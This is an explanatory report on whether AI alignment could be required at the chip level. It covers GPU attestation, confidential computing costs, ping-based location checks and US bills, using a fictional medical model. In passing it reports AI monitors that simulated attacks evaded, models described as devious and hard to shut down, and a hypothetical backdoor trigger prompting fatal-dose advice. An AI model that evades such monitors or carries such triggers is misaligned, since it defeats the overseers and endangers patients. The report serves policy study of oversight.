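# Can AI alignment be required in hardware? What chips can verify and what they cannot

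## What a hardware-level alignment requirement would ask of a chip

A hardware-level alignment requirement is a proposed rule that the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems must provide some guarantee about those systems' safety. Alignment is the property that an AI system pursues the goals intended for it, including in situations nobody tested. For example, a customer-service model meant to resolve complaints is misaligned if it has learned to close tickets unread whenever nobody checks, even though its weekly figures may look the same as those of an aligned model that resolves the complaints. Developers now train and test for alignment entirely in software. Hardware proposals would move part of the checking into the chip.

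A hardware-level requirement would apply to AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. They appeal to regulators in large part because they are physical. Somebody has to manufacture, buy and house a chip, whereas anyone can copy code or data and send it across a border in seconds. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that a handful of companies dominate the supply chain, and that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule could therefore cover these chips without affecting nearly all other devices that contain a processor.

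Doubts about existing off switches are another motive. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI has an AI monitor read its agents' reasoning and alert staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks evaded the monitor every time, and it reliably caught only 8. These defences consist of software and people, and they all depend on hardware that stops when someone tells it to.

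### What passes through the chip

A neural network computes with weights, which are numbers set during training. If a toy network has the weights 0.5 and −0.25 and receives the inputs 2 and 4, the chip calculates 0.5 × 2 + (−0.25) × 4 = 0. A large language model does the same kind of sum with billions of weights, after other software has turned the user's words into numbers.

Training changes the weights. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes it as processing random starting weights together with a dataset until the weights do better at some task. Suppose the toy network should have output 1 instead of 0. A standard correction rule changes the weights to 0.6 and −0.05, so the sum for its one training example becomes 0.6 × 2 + (−0.05) × 4 = 1, which is the correct answer.

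Everything the chip handled in that episode was an instruction (multiply, add, store), a number, or a transfer of numbers to and from memory. No one could tell from the arithmetic whether the 1 stood for "this patient is ill" or "this customer will pay more". The chip multiplies numbers in the same way for a cake recipe as for a fraudulent e-mail, and what the recipient of the e-mail does next happens outside the chip.

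Extra hardware could make somewhat more checking possible. Petrie and colleagues propose enclosing each accelerator together with a second, secure processor (later work calls it a guarantee processor) that could read all the data and instructions going in and out, along with part of the accelerator's internal state. In principle, this processor could turn the numbers back into text and have another AI model assess what the text means. But the judgement would come from that model, which can be wrong in all the ways software can be wrong, and the chip would confirm only that it had run the model.

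A chip also lacks information about the larger system its work belongs to. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a mixture of experts, a system made of several networks that each handle some of the inputs. Because the networks exchange little data, it is hard for a chip running one of them to detect that the network is part of a larger system. One remedy they suggest is to require developers to report what each model is for, which would help, but the information would come from a person.

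### Fingerprints, signatures and the two parties

Nearly every proposal uses the same three cryptography and security tools. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes unpredictably if any bit of the file changes. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the fingerprint of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A file of model weights has a fingerprint of the same length, which identifies the model but doesn't show whether the model is any good.

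A digital signature ties a file to whoever approved it. The signer computes it from the file and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A manufacturer can sign its firmware and build the public key into the chip, so that the chip starts only firmware the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and colleagues propose that several parties sign each change to the rules, so an update might need signatures from three of five governments.

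The remaining tool is a division of roles between a prover, which makes a claim about its computing, and a verifier, which checks the claim without trusting the prover. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), the prover is the operator of a data centre and the verifier is an auditor. Taps on the cables hash everything that enters or leaves the building, and the auditor receives only the hashes. The auditor can later pick a hash and demand the original data, which goes to a separate facility for checking. If the operator has since altered even one character, the data's hash will not match the one the auditor holds.

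Cankaya and colleagues distinguish three jobs: capturing the evidence, replaying the computation to confirm that it matches what the operator declared, and deciding whether the rules permit it. Their device captures the evidence. They write that they do not address which workloads a society should allow. People who talk about safety in hardware often leave it unclear which of these jobs they want the chip to do, so "alignment in hardware" has at least three meanings.

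### Three readings of the requirement

On the most modest reading, the chip would only report information, and people would judge what it means. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay published by the think tank IFP, want developers to be able to prove that a model passed certain safety evaluations without handing the model over to an auditor. They compare today's AI market to the used-car trade before the odometer, when buyers hesitated because they could not tell how far a car had travelled. The comparison is a good one, partly because it also shows the limits of verification, since a buyer who knows the true mileage still has to decide whether the brakes are sound.

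According to the IFP essay, reporting chips could cover the amount of computation, the chip's location, test results and, "more ambitiously", confirmation that a model has had safety fine-tuning (extra training meant to make it behave) or has never trained on data useful for biological weapons. Each of these reports concerns something that happened. Alignment depends on whether the safety fine-tuning worked, and a report that a developer carried it out does not establish that.

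A stricter requirement would have the chip block whatever lacks a permit. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that need a valid operating licence to run at all, according to Axios. Petrie and colleagues apply the idea to individual models. Above some size, a chip would run a model only if given a receipt showing that the model had passed certain evaluations. The chip would hash the weights, compare the result with the hash on the receipt, verify the signature, and run the model only if both checks passed.

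A chip that ran only models with a signed permit would work roughly like a web browser, which checks for a certificate signed by a recognised authority before it treats a connection as secure. But web authorities check something well defined, chiefly that the applicant controls the site's address. Nobody yet has an agreed procedure for establishing that a model is aligned, so an authority that signed permits for models would have to rely on something it can establish, such as a test score or the fact that the weights are the ones a known company released. If the authority issued a permit by mistake, the chip would still run the model. The chip would also block a hobbyist's harmless modification, because any change to the weights changes their hash, which would then no longer match the permit.

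Petrie and colleagues see two advantages in blocking over reporting. The chip's owner need not tell a regulator anything, and the rule binds even someone who does not fear punishment. They also note that blocking requires the regulator to write a program that can classify any future computation, including kinds nobody has invented, whereas under reporting the operator can help arrange a computation so that it is easy to check. O'Gara and colleagues likewise treat visibility and enforcement as separate kinds of mechanism, and they would reserve licensing for cases where the risks warrant it.

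The most ambitious version of the requirement would build alignment itself into the chip. Richard Ho, then OpenAI's head of hardware, came closest to stating this in *Agents, Architecture, and Alignment*, his keynote at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara in September 2025. "It has to be built into the hardware," he said, according to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*. He argued that safety work mostly happens in software and relies on the assumption that the hardware is secure, that it will do the right thing and that someone can pull the plug. He was unwilling to assume this because "the models are really devious".

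Ho's proposals were more conventional than the slogan. He called for kill switches in the system that coordinates a cluster of chips, sensors in the silicon to detect abnormal patterns of computation and memory use, and secure enclaves, which are areas of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter by software. The Next Platform adds that the enclaves and trusted execution paths would "enforce alignment policies at the chip level", but those are the reporter's words, and the same article explains alignment as the safety and reliability of models in production, a looser idea than the pursuit of intended goals. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, a second account of the speech, lists much the same devices and does not mention alignment policies. The sensors would report abnormal activity and the kill switches would stop it, but neither would give a model good aims.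 Ho's argument does not need them to, because he wanted a way to shut down a hostile model that the model could not prevent. OpenAI has since designed Jalapeño, its own chip for running models, and the summary of Ho's August 2026 talk about it in OpenAI (2026) is about speed.

A literal requirement for alignment in hardware would need a circuit that performs the arithmetic of aligned models and fails on that of misaligned ones. The toy network shows why this is difficult, because a model with a good aim and a model with a bad one can perform the same calculation. A manufacturer could etch one model's weights permanently into a chip. This would fix which model the chip runs, but it would also make any misalignment in that model permanent.

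### Six claims about one model

Reporting and blocking both depend on deciding what to report or demand. Suppose a fictional company called Larkfield has trained a model called Heron to answer patients' questions about their medicines. A regulator who wanted assurance about Heron might ask for six certificates.

| Claim | What Heron's certificate would state | What it would rest on |
|---|---|---|
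| Which software | "These chips ran the weights with hash 7c1e…04, under firmware signed by the chips' manufacturer." | A signed report from each chip, known as attestation |
| Where and how much | "20,000 chips in Oregon spent 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on Heron between 3 March and 9 June." | Location checks and counters |
| How trained | "Training code b20d…, applied to dataset 91fa… from random starting weights, produced weights 7c1e…04. The dataset contains none of the listed papers on pathogens." | Logs of the data, code, settings and intermediate weights |
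| For what purpose | "Larkfield made Heron to inform patients, and Heron pursues that aim and no other." | Larkfield's word, and whatever an expert can infer |
| How it behaves in tests | "Weights 7c1e…04 answered the 10,000 questions of test set 3ac8… and gave dangerous advice on 3." | A recorded test run |
| How it behaves always | "Heron will give no patient dangerous advice, whatever the question or the circumstances." | A mathematical proof, if one could exist |

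The other certificates depend on the one for software identity, because a test result means little unless the tested model is the one patients will use. Ammann and Dalrymple complain that with present-day evaluations, an outsider without access to the model cannot be confident that the developer tested the model in question or left it unchanged afterwards. Repeating the same hash in each certificate would close that gap.

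Total computation is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the time it runs. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second for 98 days, or about 8.5 million seconds, it performs 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 20,000 chips together perform 6.8 × 10²⁵. A counter can record that total. At least in principle, it can also record training, because a training run is a very long series of such operations, and it can record a test, because the chip runs a test like any other computation.

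A chip cannot verify a claim about purpose, because purpose is not an operation on a chip. The word is also ambiguous. It could mean Larkfield's reasons, the objective written into the training code, or whatever goals Heron acquired during training, and a regulator worried about alignment cares most about the last of these. A chip cannot verify the claim about how Heron always behaves for a different reason, which is that the claim concerns computations no chip has yet performed. If Heron reads text in units drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible questions 100 units long, and the test covered 10,000. To get from the test to the guarantee, somebody would have to reason about every input at once and give the chip an argument it could check. This is the idea behind proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof of its own safety.

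A permit could be conditional on any of the six claims, including the last. The chip would then check the permit's signature, and confidence in the claim would depend on what the signer had done to establish it.

### What legislators have asked for

US federal law has covered little of this list. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as O’Gara and colleagues note. The requirement concerned only the amount of computation, and it relied on the company rather than the chip to report it. Heron would have fallen below the threshold.

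The 2026 federal proposals that come closest to a hardware requirement would demand no more of the chip. The Chip Security Act concerns where exported chips end up. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that the act was bound for the annual defence bill but was not yet law. An earlier version of its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), provides that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch. No US federal measure found so far would require a chip to certify anything beyond the first two rows of the table. European, Chinese and American state law may differ.

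One bill does address alignment, but it places the duty on companies rather than chips. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system, outside structured testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which is close to a legal definition of misalignment. It applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from systems whose computation would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop such a system and cut off its users, and to report a loss of control within 15 days of learning of it. A company that disobeyed an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a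 day. After a shutdown order, officials would confirm compliance through audits, telemetry, site visits or other forensic review. A chip might supply some of the telemetry, but the bill does not require it to. The bill also does not specify how anyone would recognise an unintended goal before the system had acted on it.

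## Attestation: how a chip shows which software and model it is running

Of Heron's six certificates, the one for software identity is the closest to a product customers can buy today. It depends on attestation, in which a chip signs a report identifying its hardware and the firmware and software it is running. (Firmware is the low-level software that a device's components run, beneath the operating system.) Chip makers sell attestation mainly to customers who rent computers and want to know that the owner cannot read their data. A regulator would instead use it to check on the customers.

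Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre GPU, is a good example. Nvidia publishes few specifications for this part of the chip, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process from patents, talks, the source code of one component and original experiments.

Attestation starts at the factory, where Nvidia burns a different private key into fuses on each chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards. Nvidia also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU. All the chip's later security claims depend on the private key and the circuitry that protects it, which together are called the root of trust.

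When the chip powers on, code in its read-only memory checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware, and similar checks cover the firmware that loads afterwards. This procedure, called secure boot, blocks firmware that Nvidia never signed. But Gu and colleagues point out that Nvidia may have signed a version later found to have a flaw, and that someone with access to the machine can change the GPU's security settings without altering the firmware.

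To expose such problems, the chip also measures what it runs by hashing each piece of firmware and each important setting and recording the hashes. In a sound design, each layer hashes the next before starting it, so a tampered layer's hash is recorded before that layer runs. The H100's report has 64 of these records.

The verifier first sends the GPU a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, and the GPU includes this number with the hashes in the report it signs. A report containing the number must have been signed after the challenge was sent. Without this check, the operator could save a report from a time when the GPU was running the approved software and send it again later.

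The verifier then follows a chain of five certificates from the key that signed the report up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the other certificates. Finally, it compares the hashes with reference values, which Nvidia generates whenever it builds a new version of the driver or firmware. If a hash does not match, the GPU fails attestation.

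A pass means a genuine Nvidia GPU started firmware Nvidia published, with settings Nvidia expects. This is strong evidence of identity, but a verifier has to trust Nvidia at every step. The company makes the key, signs the certificate and issues the reference values, and outsiders cannot read most of the hashed firmware. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two small processors inside the GPU writes the report, because Nvidia's patents point to one and a company presentation to the other.

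### Enclaves on the CPU and the GPU

A GPU depends on an ordinary processor (CPU), which reads the model from disk, copies it to the GPU and passes on each user's question. Clean GPU firmware would help little if someone could tamper with the model before it reached the GPU. Secure enclaves protect the CPU's part of the work.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares the main designs. Intel's older design, SGX, isolates a single process. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that shares the physical machine with others. Ansari considers TDX more relevant to governance than SGX because an entire training job could, in principle, run inside the protected area. Ansari also warns that researchers have repeatedly broken SGX. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that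 the host's software never holds. The CPU also signs its own attestation report, which covers the software the virtual machine started with.

Nvidia's confidential computing, introduced with Hopper and continued in the next generation, Blackwell, extends the protected area to the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the sequence. The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode and resets it, and the firmware boots. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU then agree on a secret key. Attestation follows, and the customer's programs can use the GPU only if it succeeds. When the customer has finished, the system clears the GPU before shutting down the virtual machine.

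Data passes between the two processors through a "bounce buffer", memory that other software on the machine can read. The sender encrypts the data before placing it there, and the receiver decrypts it only after copying it into protected memory. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory and instead relies on access controls to keep outsiders out. The system does not defend against sophisticated physical attacks, according to Nvidia's white paper, which is a serious limitation when the person under suspicion owns the machine.

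### How many GPUs the protection covers

Frontier training runs use thousands of GPUs, and recent sources disagree about whether confidential computing covers more than one. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that current versions do not yet support workloads that span several GPUs. But in June 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid) reported measurements from eight GPUs exchanging encrypted data inside one confidential virtual machine.

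The disagreement arises because Ansari relies on the 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues. That report described the products available at the time and mentioned that Nvidia had suggested adding multi-GPU support in its next generation. Nvidia has since added it in stages.

Hopper came first, with a mode that places eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them in one confidential virtual machine. Nvidia says attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs. But the GPUs exchange data unencrypted over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. This may be why Gu and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that multi-GPU support was disabled on Hopper.

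Nvidia's documents on Blackwell were inconsistent at first. The white paper of August 2025 describes encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs, while Nvidia (2025), in the release notes for driver version 580 from the same month, allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine and called the limit temporary. The white paper seems to have described what the hardware could do, while the notes described what the software then permitted. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, someone replied that the feature would arrive in a coming release, and a user later confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with driver version 590. Asad and Grunseid used version 595. So Ansari's statement was already out of date for a single server when it appeared.

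The warning is still fair for frontier training. Larkfield's 20,000 GPUs would fill 2,500 eight-GPU servers. Each could attest separately, but their reports would not show whether the servers were working on the same training run or what data passed between them.

Connecting the servers is also harder in confidential mode, which blocks GPUDirect RDMA, a feature that lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid explain that data must instead travel from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU. They did not measure how much this longer route slows data transfer. They expect a newer standard, TDISP, to make the route unnecessary by bringing the network card inside the protected area, once the hardware and drivers support that.

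Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the company's Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends confidential computing to a whole rack, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs according to *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026). Larkfield would still need 278 such racks. The white paper, the benchmark and Ansari's survey don't describe any attested training run of frontier size, although a developer could have carried one out without announcing it.

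### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on the same server with confidential mode on and off. The server had two Intel CPUs with TDX and eight Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) GPUs. They assumed that confidential mode was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes.

| Job | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a 229-billion-weight model on 4 GPUs | 1.5% less output |
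| Running the same model on 8 GPUs | 2.8% and 3.6% less output, in two sessions |
| Running an 8-billion-weight model on 1 GPU, with software as shipped | 34–39% less output |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model on 8 GPUs, in 16-bit numbers | 13% more time per step |
| Training the same model in 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |
| Training a mixture of experts with about 43 billion weights on 8 GPUs | 11% more time per step |

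The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down. The delay comes when the CPU submits work to the GPU, because each instruction has to cross an encrypted channel, which takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In one test, the software made about 185 submissions for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling submissions together.

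The 34–39% loss also came mainly from software. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for each result to reach the CPU before starting the next step, whereas normally the transfer and the next step overlap. Asad and Grunseid fixed this with a patch that brought the loss below 1%. They tested it on a 72-billion-weight model rather than the 8-billion-weight one, so the two losses are not directly comparable, but the explanation fits the measurements.

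Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. It slowed NVLink by roughly 10 to 18%, and it slows the system most while the model is reading a question, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data then. The eight-GPU system produced about 1% less output when answers were 2,048 tokens long (tokens are the word-sized units a model reads and writes), but 14% less when they were 256 tokens long. Heron's replies to patients are short, so its loss would probably be closer to 14%.

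Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, based on a 397-billion-weight model running on a newer Blackwell system. But its table shows losses from 1% to 7.5% across 14 settings, with losses above 2% in 12 of them.

These slowdowns would not be a serious obstacle to a rule about models in use, provided that operators updated their software. Training would slow down more. If the 13% penalty held across all of Larkfield's servers, Heron's 98-day training run would take about 111 days. Nobody has yet shown what the penalty would be at that scale.

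### What a GPU's report contains

After checking a GPU's report, Nvidia's software turns the result into a list of claims. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* sets out the current version, which has 31 claims for each GPU. They include the hardware model, a unique identifier for the chip, the driver and firmware versions, and the random number from the challenge. Others show whether secure boot was on, whether debugging was off and whether the measurements matched the reference values. Most of the rest concern the certificates and the steps of the check. The list is the same for a single Blackwell GPU as for a Hopper one, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

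No entry identifies the AI model, its weights, its training data, its prompts or the program the customer is running. The list also leaves out the chip's location and how much computation it has done. A GPU running Heron and a GPU running a weather forecast could produce claims that differ only in the chip's identifier and the random number.

Even the driver entry covers less than its name suggests. In another developer forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user described loading a modified driver on a Hopper system and finding that the GPU still passed attestation. Somebody replied that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads onto it, and that Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. The user concluded that the CPU's attestation has to cover the driver, because the driver handles the keys that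 protect data on its way to the GPU.

A verifier therefore needs both reports. In the arrangement Intel describes, an Intel service checks the CPU's evidence and an Nvidia service checks the GPU's. The model's identity has to come from the CPU's side.

### Attesting Heron's weights

Suppose the regulator wants Larkfield to show that a server in Oregon is running the declared version of Heron, whose weights have the hash 7c1e…04. Larkfield writes a small program called a loader, which hashes the weights file and copies the same bytes to the GPU. The regulator's engineers read the source code, build the virtual machine that contains the loader and the Nvidia driver, and note that its measurement is e58d…. The check then works like this:

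1. The regulator sends the server a new random number.
2. The loader hashes the weights inside protected memory, gets 7c1e…04, and sends the same weights to the GPU over the encrypted link.
3. The GPU signs a report that contains the random number.
4. The loader combines the random number, the weights' hash and the GPU's report into a single hash. It places this in a small field that the CPU's report reserves for such data, and the CPU signs the report, which also contains the measurement e58d….
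5. The regulator checks both signatures, compares the measurements with the expected values, and recomputes the combined hash.

This check depends on the loader. Larkfield could write a dishonest loader that reported 7c1e…04 no matter what it loaded, but then the virtual machine's measurement would no longer be e58d…. The CPU shows which loader ran, and people have read that loader's code, so they know how it handled the weights.

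Larkfield could also encrypt the weights and release the key only to a server that passes attestation. This would make the weights harder to steal and prevent unapproved software from opening them. Nvidia describes this use of attestation in its article on performance.

If every check succeeds, the regulator can conclude that a known program loaded these exact weights onto a genuine GPU. If Heron harmed a patient, investigators would know which weights to examine, and Larkfield could find every other server that had attested the same hash.

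The regulator cannot conclude that the weights are safe. If someone had tampered with Heron's training so that it recommended a fatal dose whenever a question contained a certain phrase, Larkfield could still declare the hash of those weights in good faith, and the server would attest it correctly.

The hash also leaves out much of what determines Heron's answers. Developers usually insert standing instructions before each user's question. Larkfield could add an instruction to recommend its own brand of painkiller whenever possible, and patients would get different advice from the same weights. It could also connect Heron to a tool that orders prescriptions, and a mistake would then lead to delivery of the wrong drug instead of just bad advice.

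Attestation can also miss later changes, since Nvidia notes that it typically happens once, at startup. An hour later, Larkfield might load an adapter, a small file of adjustments that changes the model's behavior but not the original weights file. It might also restart the server with a newer model.

Larkfield could close part of this gap by putting the standing instructions and the tools' code inside the measured virtual machine, and by writing the loader to accept one weights file and no adapters until the next restart. The regulator could ask for new reports at random times. It could then be certain of the identity of most of the software on the server. But patients would still type whatever they liked, and if Heron used an online drug database, the database's owner could change its contents without changing anything on Larkfield's server. The regulator would also need to check separately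 whether patients reach this server at all and whether its model is the one that passed the safety tests.

A different hash does not imply different behaviour either. If Larkfield changed one of Heron's billions of weights by a millionth, Heron's hash would change, but patients would almost certainly notice nothing. A regulator who banned a dangerous model by its hash would therefore stop only exact copies.

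### A model etched into the chip

In February 2026 Taalas, a chip start-up, announced a chip with a model etched permanently into it. This tests the distinction between identity and behaviour, because it removes almost all doubt about identity. The operator has no weights file to swap, and there is no loader to inspect. A verifier who knows the type of chip in the server knows which model the chip contains.

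The verifier would still have to trust that the manufacturer etched the weights it declared and that the chip was not counterfeit. If the chip also had rewritable memory for small adjustments to the model, the verifier would need a hash of that memory's contents. But these problems are narrower than establishing what an ordinary GPU has loaded.

Etching Heron into a chip would not make the regulator any more certain that Heron is aligned. Suppose the regulator is 90% sure that a server is running Heron and 70% sure that Heron is aligned, and that the two judgements are independent. Its confidence that patients are getting an aligned Heron is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. If Larkfield has Heron etched into a chip, the first figure rises to nearly 100% and the result to nearly 70%. To raise the result above 70%, somebody would have to learn more about Heron itself.

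Findings about an etched model would stay valid for as long as the chip was in service, whereas an update can make findings about an ordinary model obsolete within weeks. But if researchers found a hidden aim in the model, Larkfield could only filter Heron's answers with other software or throw the chips away.

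## Location, computation and licences: what a chip can measure and enforce

Heron's second certificate states that 20,000 chips in Oregon used 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the model over 98 days. A regulator could check the location and the amount of computation without judging how Heron behaves, so both are attractive to regulate. Both checks rely on the chip to report accurately. We assume for now that it does, meaning that its owner has not extracted its key or tampered with its circuits.

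### Locating a chip by the speed of light

A chip could carry a GPS receiver, but its owner could feed the receiver false signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favours a less precise method that is harder to fool. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark times the exchange, called a ping.

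No signal travels faster than light. If the exchange takes a time t, the signal has covered at most c × t on its way out and back, where c is the speed of light, so the chip is at most half that far away:

distance ≤ c × t / 2

Light travels about 300,000 km a second, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the request puts the chip within 300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 km of the landmark. As in attestation, the signature and the random number show that this chip produced a fresh reply.

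Delays make the location estimate less precise, but the chip is still inside the estimated circle. Each extra millisecond, whether from computing the signature or from an indirect signal route, adds 150 km to the circle's radius. A smuggler can therefore delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer than it is. This makes a fast reply evidence of the chip's location, but a slow reply only justifies further inquiry.

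The circle's usefulness depends on how far the landmark is from the places that need to be ruled out. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replied to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could not be there or on the Chinese mainland, though it might be in Malaysia. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive in less than a millisecond to rule out China. Heron's certificate has a similar problem, because a 2-millisecond reply to a landmark in Portland, Oregon, gives a circle with a radius of 300 km, which includes Seattle. Using several landmarks with overlapping circles would narrow the area down.

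A verifier can get a smaller circle of possible locations by assuming that internet traffic moves at its usual speed, well below that of light, but this makes cheating possible again. If replies normally take 10 milliseconds from 500 km away, a smuggler with a direct private cable could make a chip 1,000 km away reply just as quickly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns about such cables and about attackers who take over a landmark and falsify its timings. It suggests building more landmarks near high-risk countries and keeping a registry of where each chip should be.

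The fullest recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), published in September by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It judges tracking methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Of the five categories it considered, only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections and inventory software were among those that did not. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, said in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

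CSET nevertheless says location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It expects the checks to raise smugglers' costs and produce leads, which it wants inspectors to follow up. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to CSET an estimate that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. By the formula, that corresponds to a timing error of only 0.2 milliseconds.

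Cost estimates vary. Ansari puts set-up and maintenance below $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the same IAPS paper as Ansari, put the firmware alone at up to $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both estimates are small compared with a chip maker's profits.

A chip in a crate or a warehouse also cannot answer a ping until someone installs it and connects it to a network. An inspector, by contrast, can see a server without knowing whether it is real. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replicas with relabelled serial numbers. A replica could not have answered a ping, because it would not have had the chip's key.

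Supporters and critics of location checks agree that the checks do not reveal what a chip is doing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for them, presents this as a privacy protection, since nobody would learn which models a chip was training or on what data. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* treats it as a defect, because a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore distinguish where a chip is from who uses it and for what. To check use, they suggest comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business and auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to it, neither of which requires the chip to measure anything.

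### What the Chip Security Act demands

Congress has focused on location. The original Chip Security Act of May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to the text from the House Select Committee on China. A House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

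The amendment to the annual defence bill that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026 allows more time and more methods. Within a year of enactment, the department would have to require covered chips sent to or moved within a foreign country to have a security mechanism "that enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern. These destinations are countries under a US arms embargo and any others the department names.

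Pings would satisfy this requirement, but so would periodic on-site audits or regular declarations by a reliable American company that controls the chips. A chip could therefore comply without measuring anything. The U.S. House text also does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not cover Larkfield's 20,000 chips in Oregon.

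By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final bill, with minimal changes. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass it, so the June wording is only a guide to what the law may say. Eastland's description mentions location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the choice of methods remained.

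In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The same article relays an interview that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the act and has designed chips himself, gave to *MIT Technology Review*. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could meet the requirement, but that they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

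Foster wants the act to pass, and his account is the only evidence of what Nvidia said in private, but public evidence supports it. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the ping method has already worked on H100 chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify the identity and location of chips during government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the software's coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs.

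It is now fairly clear that chips can be tracked, but much less clear how well tracking works against a determined smuggler. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how audits will check location, and that the number of GPUs covered does not measure how well the tool detects diversion. An earlier industry letter, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, asked for a feasibility review before any legislation. The June text partly meets this request by giving the Commerce Department 210 days to assess the available methods and report to Congress.

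### Counting the computation

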